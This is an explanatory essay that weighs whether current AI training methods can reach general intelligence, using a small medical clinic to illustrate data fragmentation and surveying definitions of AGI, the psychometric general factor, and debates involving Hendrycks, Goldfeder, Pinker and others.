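# Can current AI methods reach general intelligence? The arguments from human breadth and fragmented data

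## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks. Several companies aim to build one. Researchers disagree about whether current methods can produce it. Some doubt it because people can do so many different things, and the records from which a machine might learn to do them are fragmented.

Running a small medical clinic illustrates both human breadth and fragmented data. In a single morning, the doctor who owns the clinic may diagnose a rash, calm a frightened father, dispute a bill with an insurer and decide whether she can afford a second nurse. As an illustration, the table lists some of her abilities and where an AI developer might look for a record of each.

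| Ability | Where a record might exist | What stands in a developer's way |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which diseases cause a given rash | Textbooks, journals, public health websites | Little, apart from paywalls |
| Diagnosing the patient in the room | The clinic's own files | Privacy law; every clinic keeps separate files in its own format |
| Choosing a billing code | Published rules; the insurer's history of paid and refused claims | The rules are public, but the insurer keeps the claims |
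| Noticing that a regular patient looks unwell | Almost nowhere | The doctor may not be able to say what she noticed |
| Calming a frightened parent | Nowhere, unless someone taped the conversation | Consent; good doctors differ on how to do it |
| Deciding whether to hire a nurse | Accounts, emails, the owner's memory | Different people hold the pieces, and nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out |

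The right-hand column describes data fragmentation, meaning that the data needed to learn human abilities are scattered among owners, restricted, contradictory or nonexistent. Unspoken skill was also a problem for earlier AI methods. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words. Today's systems learn from examples instead of such rules, but they can do so only if someone has the examples.

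### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. AGI must match the breadth of human cognition, meaning the range of different abilities people have, as opposed to how good they are at any one of them.
2. That breadth consists of many largely separate abilities.
3. Current systems learn an ability mainly from data about that ability.
4. For many abilities, such data are fragmented.

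If all four claims are true, developers who continue with current methods will produce systems with large gaps in their abilities, and those gaps will be in the areas with the worst records.

Published versions of the argument tend to rely on one or two of the premises and leave the rest unstated. Sammons (2026) argues from breadth in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, saying that AI covers only "a thin slice of what we call intelligence". Researchers who take AGI seriously as a goal often accept the breadth premise too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science for a taxonomy meant to cover the breadth of human intelligence, though it allows that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to machines. How much breadth to require depends on the definition of AGI, and definitions differ. Quattrociocchi, Capraro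 and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term originally required flexible competence in new situations rather than success on a fixed set of tests.

The obvious evidence that abilities are separate is the uneven record of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes their capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in an image. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, and particular failures of this kind often disappear with the next model. Still, the unevenness counts against the view that competence at hard tasks brings competence at easy ones.

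### How developers train a model

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about training. A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Before training, the weights are useless. Developers set them in two main stages.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large collections of text, images or other data. For example, given "The patient has a fever and a stiff", the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The penalty for the prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed in the original text. If that token was "neck" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make that penalty slightly smaller, and the process repeats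 with the next token. Over enough text, the easiest way to keep the penalty low is to learn grammar, then facts, and then some of the regularities behind the facts, such as which symptoms occur together. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The quantities of training data are enormous. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, reports the same ranges for text and images and lists no audio or video.

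But the penalty applies only to what is in the collection. If no text records an ability, the model never has to predict anything about it, so nothing directly pushes the weights towards it. Much of what happens in a clinic is missing from the collection. OpenAI's web crawler is not designed to get past paywalls or into password-protected pages, and Anthropic describes a similar policy, so neither crawler should be reading patient files. Both companies also obtain private datasets from third parties, but they describe these so generally that an outsider cannot tell how much clinical material they contain. Recordings can also lose information in training, because OpenAI uses audio and video partly as transcripts and captions. A transcript of a consultation includes the doctor's words but not what she did with her hands.

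Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly. Developers then refine it, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Suppose a developer wants a model that fills in insurance claims. The model makes sixteen attempts at the same claim, a program checks each against the insurer's published rules, and the algorithm makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all sixteen fail, the scores don't show which attempt was closest to correct, and the model learns little. RL therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining, because a model that didn't understand billing would rarely produce an attempt worth rewarding.

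The insurance check is a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute reliably. The standard examples are whether software passes its tests and whether a checker accepts a mathematical proof. Most of the doctor's day has no such reward, so companies pay people to judge the answers instead. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao asks a model questions drawn from her decades of practice, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a doctor, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor's experts grade the answers against a rubric that they write with others in their field.

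Someone must also build the RL environment where the model practises, which is a simulated task with its tools and a scoring rule. In an example from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a developer who wants better slide decks buys a working copy of PowerPoint and a rubric written by consultants or designers. For programming, vendors buy companies' old code, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes. An environment often serves only one domain, so developers buy many of them. The trade is growing quickly. An executive at Scale AI, a large training-data company, said in Kantrowitz's (2026) *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that RL made up more than half of the firm's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

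This changes what counts as missing data. Pretraining requires a record of the ability, while RL requires a task and a trustworthy, consistent way to score it. In *Why AGI is impossible*, Bachman illustrates the need for consistency with a model that is rewarded half the time for 1 + 1 = 2 and half the time for 1 + 1 = 3, and has a hard time learning anything. He expects models to master diagnosis, because most doctors agree about most ailments, and to struggle with fine art, where no such agreement exists. By his test, a model in the clinic can learn to diagnose the rash but may not be able to learn how to talk with the frightened father.

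After training, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer changes them. A newly hired doctor picks up the habits of a particular clinic within weeks. A deployed model can read notes about those habits, but working at the clinic doesn't change its weights.

### Three strengths of conclusion

Critics draw at least three conclusions from material like this: that AGI is impossible in principle, that current methods cannot reach it, or that it will not come soon. They often shift from one to another. Sammons does so in one phrase when he writes that AGI "isn't happening any time soon, if ever".

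The claim that AGI is impossible is the hardest to support. Bachman makes it in his title, but his reasoning concerns what RL can do with inconsistent rewards, and at a key point he limits it to "current training paradigms". His remedy is to redefine AGI so that the term covers only tasks on which professionals agree. Human artists learn their trade without a consensus on what good art is, so a lack of consensus cannot stop every possible learner. A software engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, writing for Techpoint Africa, calls AGI "completely infeasible" but starts from flaws in training datasets, and those flaws concern only the datasets people have assembled so far.

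The claim that current methods cannot reach AGI has more careful defenders. Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that present and foreseeable models depend on people to supply well-structured problems, architecture and training data, and so lack the autonomy that AGI requires. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) explicitly separates the two conclusions. It assumes that non-human general intelligence is possible in principle, then argues that the data-driven approach is wrong because what researchers lack is theory.

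"Not soon" is a claim about dates, and it neither implies nor follows from the claim that current methods cannot reach general intelligence. Current methods might be sufficient and still take thirty years, if developers had to pay doctors to write out every part of medicine. Or current methods might be insufficient, and somebody might find better ones next year. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to try to do so.

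Even if all four premises are true, they cannot establish impossibility. Premise 3 describes current systems and premise 4 describes current records, and both could change. The premises can instead support one of the weaker conclusions, and which one depends on whether the gaps in the data are permanent or just expensive to fill.

### What the optimists deny

Scaling optimists expect larger models, with more data and computing power, to reach AGI, and they answer each premise. On breadth, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects within a couple of years an AGI that is still jagged but can do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. On separateness, optimists reply that intelligence is a quantity developers can increase, and that the various abilities rise with it. The writing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treats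 intelligence as a quantity, according to *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026), which objects that nobody has justified the idea. On learning, optimists reply that large models pick up "something genuinely general about intelligence", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the position. On fragmentation, they reply that developers can manufacture or buy the data they lack. OpenAI reports doing both for GPT-6 Astra, using synthetic data where specialised material is scarce and having professionals create examples of real work.

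Another reply doesn't depend on rejecting the premises. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widespread expectation in AI circles that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems. If so, developers need to give AI systems one ability first, the ability to do AI research, which is unusually well documented. Those systems would then work on the remaining abilities.

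### Why transfer carries the most weight

Of the four premises, the third does the most work. It denies that transfer, the improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another, is strong enough to make up for missing data. A simple sum shows how much hangs on this. Let *Dᵢ* be the amount of data about ability *i*, let *t* be the fraction of other abilities' data that is useful for it, and let the effective data be

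*Eᵢ* = *Dᵢ* + *t* × (the sum of *Dⱼ* over all other abilities *j*).

Suppose one ability has no records of its own, while 500 others have 100 units of data each, or 50,000 in all. If *t* is zero, the model has no data to draw on for that ability. If *t* is 0.01, it has the equivalent of 500 units, five times what each of the other abilities has from its own records. If *t* is 0.0001, it has only 5. Strong transfer therefore makes the breadth of human ability a minor obstacle and gaps in the data much less important. If transfer is weak, developers must pay for each ability separately, which is already expensive. Mercor's chief executive puts demand for its experts at three to four times what the company can supply, and it advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

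The amount of real transfer between two tasks varies with how similar they are. Practice at arithmetic presumably helps more with keeping the clinic's accounts than with talking to frightened parents. The argument depends on how quickly the benefit fades as tasks grow less alike, which experiments can measure.

Opinion is divided on how well models generalise. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports the argument that language models mainly store a vast collection of "special cases", whereas the human brain forms compact abstractions. If so, skills learned on one task should transfer poorly to others. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that RL has been proven to produce some generalisation but has "fundamental limitations". Scale AI has a commercial interest in the question, since it builds training environments and would sell fewer of them if models learned more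 from each one. Developers' buying habits also suggest that transfer is limited, though not decisively, since a company in a hurry might train a model directly on spreadsheets even if the model would eventually have learned the skill without that training.

The breadth of large models' current abilities, which optimists cite, is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained on most of the public internet would seem broad with or without transfer, because its training data cover so many abilities. Abilities about which the data contained almost nothing would be more informative, but outsiders have trouble identifying them because developers disclose so little about the data.

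## Which human abilities count as general intelligence

How much transfer developers need depends on how many abilities a system must have to count as AGI. Premise 1 requires the system to match the breadth of human cognition, but that could mean the breadth of a typical adult, of an expert in each field, or of humanity as a whole.

The doctor who owns the clinic is a typical adult in most respects. She can follow a film, plan a holiday and tell when a friend is upset. She is an expert only in medicine, so she hires an accountant if the tax office audits her and a lawyer if the insurer sues. If the standard is a typical adult, a system would have to match her at everyday tasks like these. If the standard is experts, it would also have to match the accountant and the lawyer. If the standard is humanity as a whole, it would have to do anything that any person can do, and perhaps also what people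 manage only in large groups, such as designing an airliner.

Published definitions differ in the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its yardstick and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several other definitions. OpenAI's requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearer to the expert yardstick, since employers pay specialists for much of that work. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which, read literally, makes humanity as a whole the yardstick.

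The argument from variety gets stronger as the list of abilities gets longer. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of reaching the human standard at any one ability, independently of the rest. Its chance of reaching the standard at all 10 of 10 abilities is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For 1,000 abilities, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Real abilities are not fully independent, and transfer between them would improve those odds, but adding abilities to the list never makes the test easier. However, every individual person would also fail the 1,000-ability test, so showing that a machine falls short of all humanity combined does not show that it is less general than a person.

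The standard for general intelligence also determines which gaps in the data matter. If the standard is a typical adult, a system doesn't need an insurer's history of refused claims, because a typical adult has never seen one. But it does need to be able to calm a frightened child and learn a new job within months, as most adults can. Under this standard, many private, specialist records are no longer relevant, and the gaps that still matter are in everyday skills that people rarely write down.

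### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that people call it general because an educated adult can do a wide range of things, and because humans as a species seem able to specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both reasons circular, because people judge generality by tasks chosen from the things humans already do.

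Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Carlsen has adapted to chess about as well as a human can, yet a programmer can write a program that plays far better without much difficulty. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen looks good only next to other humans. They say evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people adapt well only within that range.

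In December 2025, Hassabis replied to LeCun on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis argued that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and wouldn't help Hassabis's argument even if it were true. They argue that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

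Hassabis and LeCun disagree little about the facts, as an example from chess shows. A patient person with enough paper could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and, in principle, beat Magnus Carlsen. If the program examines 40 million positions in a game and the person needs ten minutes for each, the game would take about 760 years. Hassabis can point out that the person would eventually finish, while LeCun can point out that nobody lives that long. LeCun's point is stronger for comparing machines with people, because every test of a machine also has a time limit.

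Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, had made a similar case with a stricter definition. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so humans are not general if some other agent can learn even one task that no human could master. He suggests that one way to find such a task is to estimate how fast people learn it and show that even 120 years would be too short. He also lists things that programs could do by 2020 and unaided people could not, such as predicting someone's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina.

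Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Suppose a surgeon cut the nerve in infancy and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed, random order. No information would be lost, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people. If he is right, human learning depends on assumptions built into the brain and fails where they don't hold.

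These examples make it hard to call human intelligence fully general, but they are less useful for deciding whether a machine could match people. Yampolskiy accepts that his definition makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence. Under that definition, a machine could match every human who ever lived and still not count as AGI.

If human intelligence is specialised, premise 1 becomes easier to satisfy in one respect, because a machine has to match only a limited range of abilities. But that range includes many abilities that are difficult for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking, and well at tasks people find hard, such as chess. People also rarely write instructions for what comes naturally to them, so some of the abilities most central to human life are likely to be the most poorly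 recorded.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must be able to do tasks from the start or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

Whether general intelligence is defined by what someone can already do or by what they can learn affects the argument from variety more than the choice of tasks does. A newly qualified doctor cannot use the clinic's billing software on her first day. That is a gap in her abilities under the first definition, but under the second what matters is how quickly she learns the software, and she may need only a week.

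Premises 3 and 4 fit the first kind of test, in which a system must have every ability from the start. Its developer then needs data about each ability beforehand, or enough transfer to make up for the missing data. A system that could learn on the job would get that data at the clinic, but it would have to learn from a few weeks of examples and retain what it learned, and a deployed model's weights don't change. So current systems can look close to general when tested on what they already know, but much less so when tested on what they learn on the job.

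Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which is close to how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence. They argue that speed of learning gives researchers something definite to measure, whereas testing what a system can already do requires an endless list of tasks.

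That advantage is smaller than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. A researcher who measures speed of learning still has to choose what the system should learn, because a system may learn programming quickly and learn to calm parents slowly. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Their goal is also at least as demanding as AGI, since a system that could learn to beat humans at every human task would eventually surpass humanity as a whole.

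### A definition with a score

Hendrycks and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to turn the adult standard into a test. The group includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI has arrived, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing. They start from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises the results as a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

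From the broad abilities Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains, each worth 10 points. A system with 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
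| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
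| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Memory storage, for instance, gives 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of a story or film and 3 for exact recall. Testers can grade by hand, using whatever questions suit the ability. This makes it harder for a developer to pass by training on a known set of questions, but two testers may give the same system different scores.

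Hendrycks and colleagues use the standard of a "well-educated adult", but they describe a person with 100 points as highly proficient in every domain, which few university graduates would be. The test is lenient in other ways. It omits specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100 and still be unable to run the clinic. It also omits six physical or sensory domains of the psychometric model, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes when adapting the scheme.

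GPT-5's most serious weakness was memory storage. Without it, a model has to relearn the context in every new conversation. Developers work around this by giving the model long documents or notes to read, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider these costly substitutes that fail when a task takes weeks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects the later model GPT-5.4 to do better, particularly on memory, when it runs in an agentic harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep files. Whether a file of notes counts as memory depends partly on what the test is meant to measure. People also rely on notes, but a doctor who had to reread hers every morning to learn who her patients were could not run a clinic. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that the definition leaves unclear whether a system need only perform when someone prompts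 it.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and none for a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gap. There Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

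A system can have a high overall score even if it completely lacks some abilities. Suppose it scores 100 on eight of ten equally weighted abilities and 0 on the other two. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 80. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0 because a single zero makes the product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. He uses a family of averages,

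*Mₚ* = ((*s₁*^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s₁* to *sₙ* are the scores. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. Lower values punish weaknesses more heavily. Fourati averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1, which reduces GPT-4 to 7 and GPT-5 to 24. He has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from collapsing, so the exact figures depend partly on that number.

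The choice of average also affects how much an improvement raises the overall score. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30% of the human standard and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 and its geometric mean from 0 to 54.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the full profile. But a geometric mean can't be right either, because a zero for any ability makes the whole score zero. A woman blind from birth would score 0 for visual processing and so 0 overall, although nobody doubts that she has general intelligence. Some abilities must be more essential than others, and neither equal weights nor a geometric mean shows which ones.

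Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doubts that a fixed human standard exists. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them. He concludes that a system is general only relative to a stated set of tasks, their weights, a measure of performance, and limits on time and computing power. To prove that the weights matter, he puts all the weight on one task the system does well, then all of it on one it does badly. By that method, GPT-5 would score 100 on mathematics alone and 0 on memory storage alone. The proof is correct but shows little, since any average changes if all the weight goes to one item. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20%, and shrinking the other weights equally, would lower GPT-5's total only from 57 to about 51.

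Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can make a system lose its status as an AGI. His theorem doesn't support this, because it covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition permits. If a system fails 1% of tasks and is allowed to fail 5%, more than 4% of the total weight must move to tasks it fails before it loses its status. But Majumdar is right to advise that anyone who says a system is, or can never be, an AGI should list the tasks.

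### Whether a team of specialists would count

No single person can do everything that humanity as a whole can. People cover that range by dividing the work, and AI systems might do the same. Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" are many separate systems that together could perform any task, including developing new systems. In 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues described a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability would come from many narrower agents working together.

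Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists because tasks can compete for a model's capacity. They doubt that one system trained to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a system trained only for that. When a job needs several specialists, they would have engineers design how those specialists work together. They also observe that some large models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. Whether a set of specialists counts as one system or many therefore depends partly on how they are combined, and a user who gets good answers to every question may not care about the distinction.

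Coordination matters more. To decide whether to hire a nurse, the doctor has to combine her patients' waiting times, the insurer's payments and the clinic's accounts. Three systems could each handle one of these well and still give bad advice if none of them passed on the right figure. Majumdar's own definition of AGI would exclude such a collection. It requires that a system competent at two tasks can usually combine them without needing vastly more resources, and that learning some tasks makes it better at new ones. A team could meet both conditions, but only if its members shared what they learned and could take on a task that none of them had been built for.

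Yampolskiy suggested that an agent combining all the programs that existed in 2020 would on average outperform any one person across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity treated as a single agent. Most possible problems interest no one, so a high average is weak evidence that such an agent could run a clinic.

If a team of specialized systems does count, fragmented data become less of an obstacle, because the insurer could train a system on its own claims and a hospital could train another on its own files without either giving its records to a developer. This wouldn't help with skills that nobody has recorded, such as calming the frightened father. It would also lose some transfer, since a system trained only on claims learns nothing from the hospital's files. Starting all the systems from the same pretrained model would recover some of that transfer, but only what comes from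 data the model's developer could obtain.

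## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

Premise 2 assumes that human ability consists of many largely separate abilities. A developer who trains one system on insurance claims and another on patient files makes a similar assumption, that a system can learn either skill without the other. The main evidence against the premise is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Whether this undermines the premise depends on why the scores are correlated.

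### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with the correlation coefficient, *r*. They first put each test on a common scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They then multiply each person's two converted scores together and average the results over everyone who took both tests. The correlation is 1 if each person's converted scores match exactly, 0 if the scores have no linear relationship, and negative if people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence that correlations between mental tests are overwhelmingly positive across different sets of tests, populations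 and cultures.

Researchers then ask how much of this a single number per person could capture. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variance (the total spread in the scores) as possible. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the best weights are equal and the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

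The first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance in ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5. For ten unrelated tests it accounts for 10%, no more than any one test would alone. In human data it typically accounts for 40 to 60%. Factor analysis is a similar method, but it models only the variance the tests share and leaves out measurement error and whatever is specific to each test. Spearman called the general factor *g*.

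This factor is a robust finding. *g* scores from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts educational attainment, health and performance at work. But the factor only summarizes test scores and doesn't explain them. Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a single mental capacity that would cause it. Spearman believed in such a capacity and imagined it as a kind of mental energy.

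In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that test scores could correlate in this way without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, which gives them a correlation of about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a first component that accounts for 55% of the variance, well within the range found in humans. Later theories also explain the correlations without a general ability. In one, abilities help each other develop during childhood, as when a better vocabulary makes it easier to learn history.

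The rival explanations fit the same scores but have different implications for premise 2. If Thomson is right, the mind has many separate parts, but practice at one task may help with another that uses some of the same parts. Premise 2 would then be true of the parts but partly false of the tasks.

### Multiple intelligences

The best-known alternative to *g* came from the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several distinct intelligences. He listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. Gardner deliberately started from evidence other than test scores, including brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, prodigies and savants with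 one extraordinary gift, and differences in how abilities develop.

In 2006 the psychologists Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. They found a large general factor, to which the tests of language, logic, spatial reasoning, classifying natural things and understanding other people all contributed substantially. The tests of music, bodily skill and self-knowledge were less closely related to it. Gardner objected that tests like these rely heavily on language and logic, even when they are meant to measure other abilities.

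*Infinite midwit*, an essay on the limits of language models, extends this objection to all intelligence testing. It grants that tests correlate even when psychologists design them to capture multiple intelligences. But it argues that tests need questions with definite answers, which rules out questions like "How do I live a good life?", so researchers keep finding *g* because they keep testing the same kind of problem. The essay goes too far when it claims that well-defined and ill-defined problems have "nothing to do with each other". It offers no measurements of the ill-defined kind, and *g* does predict how well people do at jobs full of such problems. Still, it is right that tests sample only some kinds of problem, and this objection applies even more strongly to tests of AI models, as the benchmarks below show.

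Gardner's clinical evidence is also compatible with the correlations between test scores. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but breaking an arm doesn't weaken the legs. Test scores show how abilities vary across a population, while brain injuries show which abilities a person can lose while keeping others. Neither shows whether a machine trained on one ability will acquire another.

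### Kelly and Pinker against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, applied the idea of many intelligences to AI in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He objected to ranking intelligence on a ladder, with insects at the bottom, then chimpanzees, ordinary people, geniuses and finally machines. He wrote that evolution has no such ladder because every living species has been adapting to its own way of life for equally long. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly thought "smarter than humans" was a meaningless phrase because minds vary along many dimensions. He also argued that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialised one.

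The engineering argument is weaker than it sounds, because a designer who faces trade-offs with fixed resources can improve everything together when given more. A modern phone is a compromise, but it takes better pictures and does sums faster than the cheap cameras and calculators of 1990. To match people, a general machine would have to beat human specialists, and it could do that while losing to specialised machines.

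Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, makes the case against a single scale more carefully, partly because he accepts *g*. In a statement that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Pinker defends IQ and *g* for studying differences between people but calls them "completely irrelevant to AI". In his view, *g* describes variation within the narrow human range and probably reflects the overall health of the nervous system. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, so a single rating is possible, but nobody could use it to learn how engines work or to design a supercar.

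Pinker also notes that computers have outdone people on parts of IQ tests since the 1970s. A few lines of code can recall a far longer string of digits than any person could. This is a good argument against treating *g* as a law of all possible minds. Digit recall correlates with vocabulary and reasoning in people, but not in a machine that can only recall digits. The correlations therefore depend on which minds are in the sample. Adding chess programs and pocket calculators to a sample of language models would shrink the general factor.

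His other analogy is with Superman's powers. No single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength, though anyone can imagine a being with all three, and steroids that increase strength will never lead to X-ray vision. People build machines that fly and machines that see through flesh, each with its own technology. He expects the same of AI, and cites self-driving cars, where progress came from years of engineering aimed at driving.

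Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have made the same objection to the computer, doubting that one device would play music, store books, handle money and carry conversations. Each task was hard, as the sceptic would have thought, but one device came to do them all. The example shows that one mechanism can underlie skills that seem unrelated, though it leaves open whether a language model is such a mechanism. Aaronson also argued that the human brain is unlikely to be near any physical limit, because the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted its size.

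### Pinker's exchange with Alexander

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and published his arguments on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. The first, as Alexander quotes it, is that predictions of catastrophe treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. Pinker holds that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it cannot know more about the world than observation and experiment allow.

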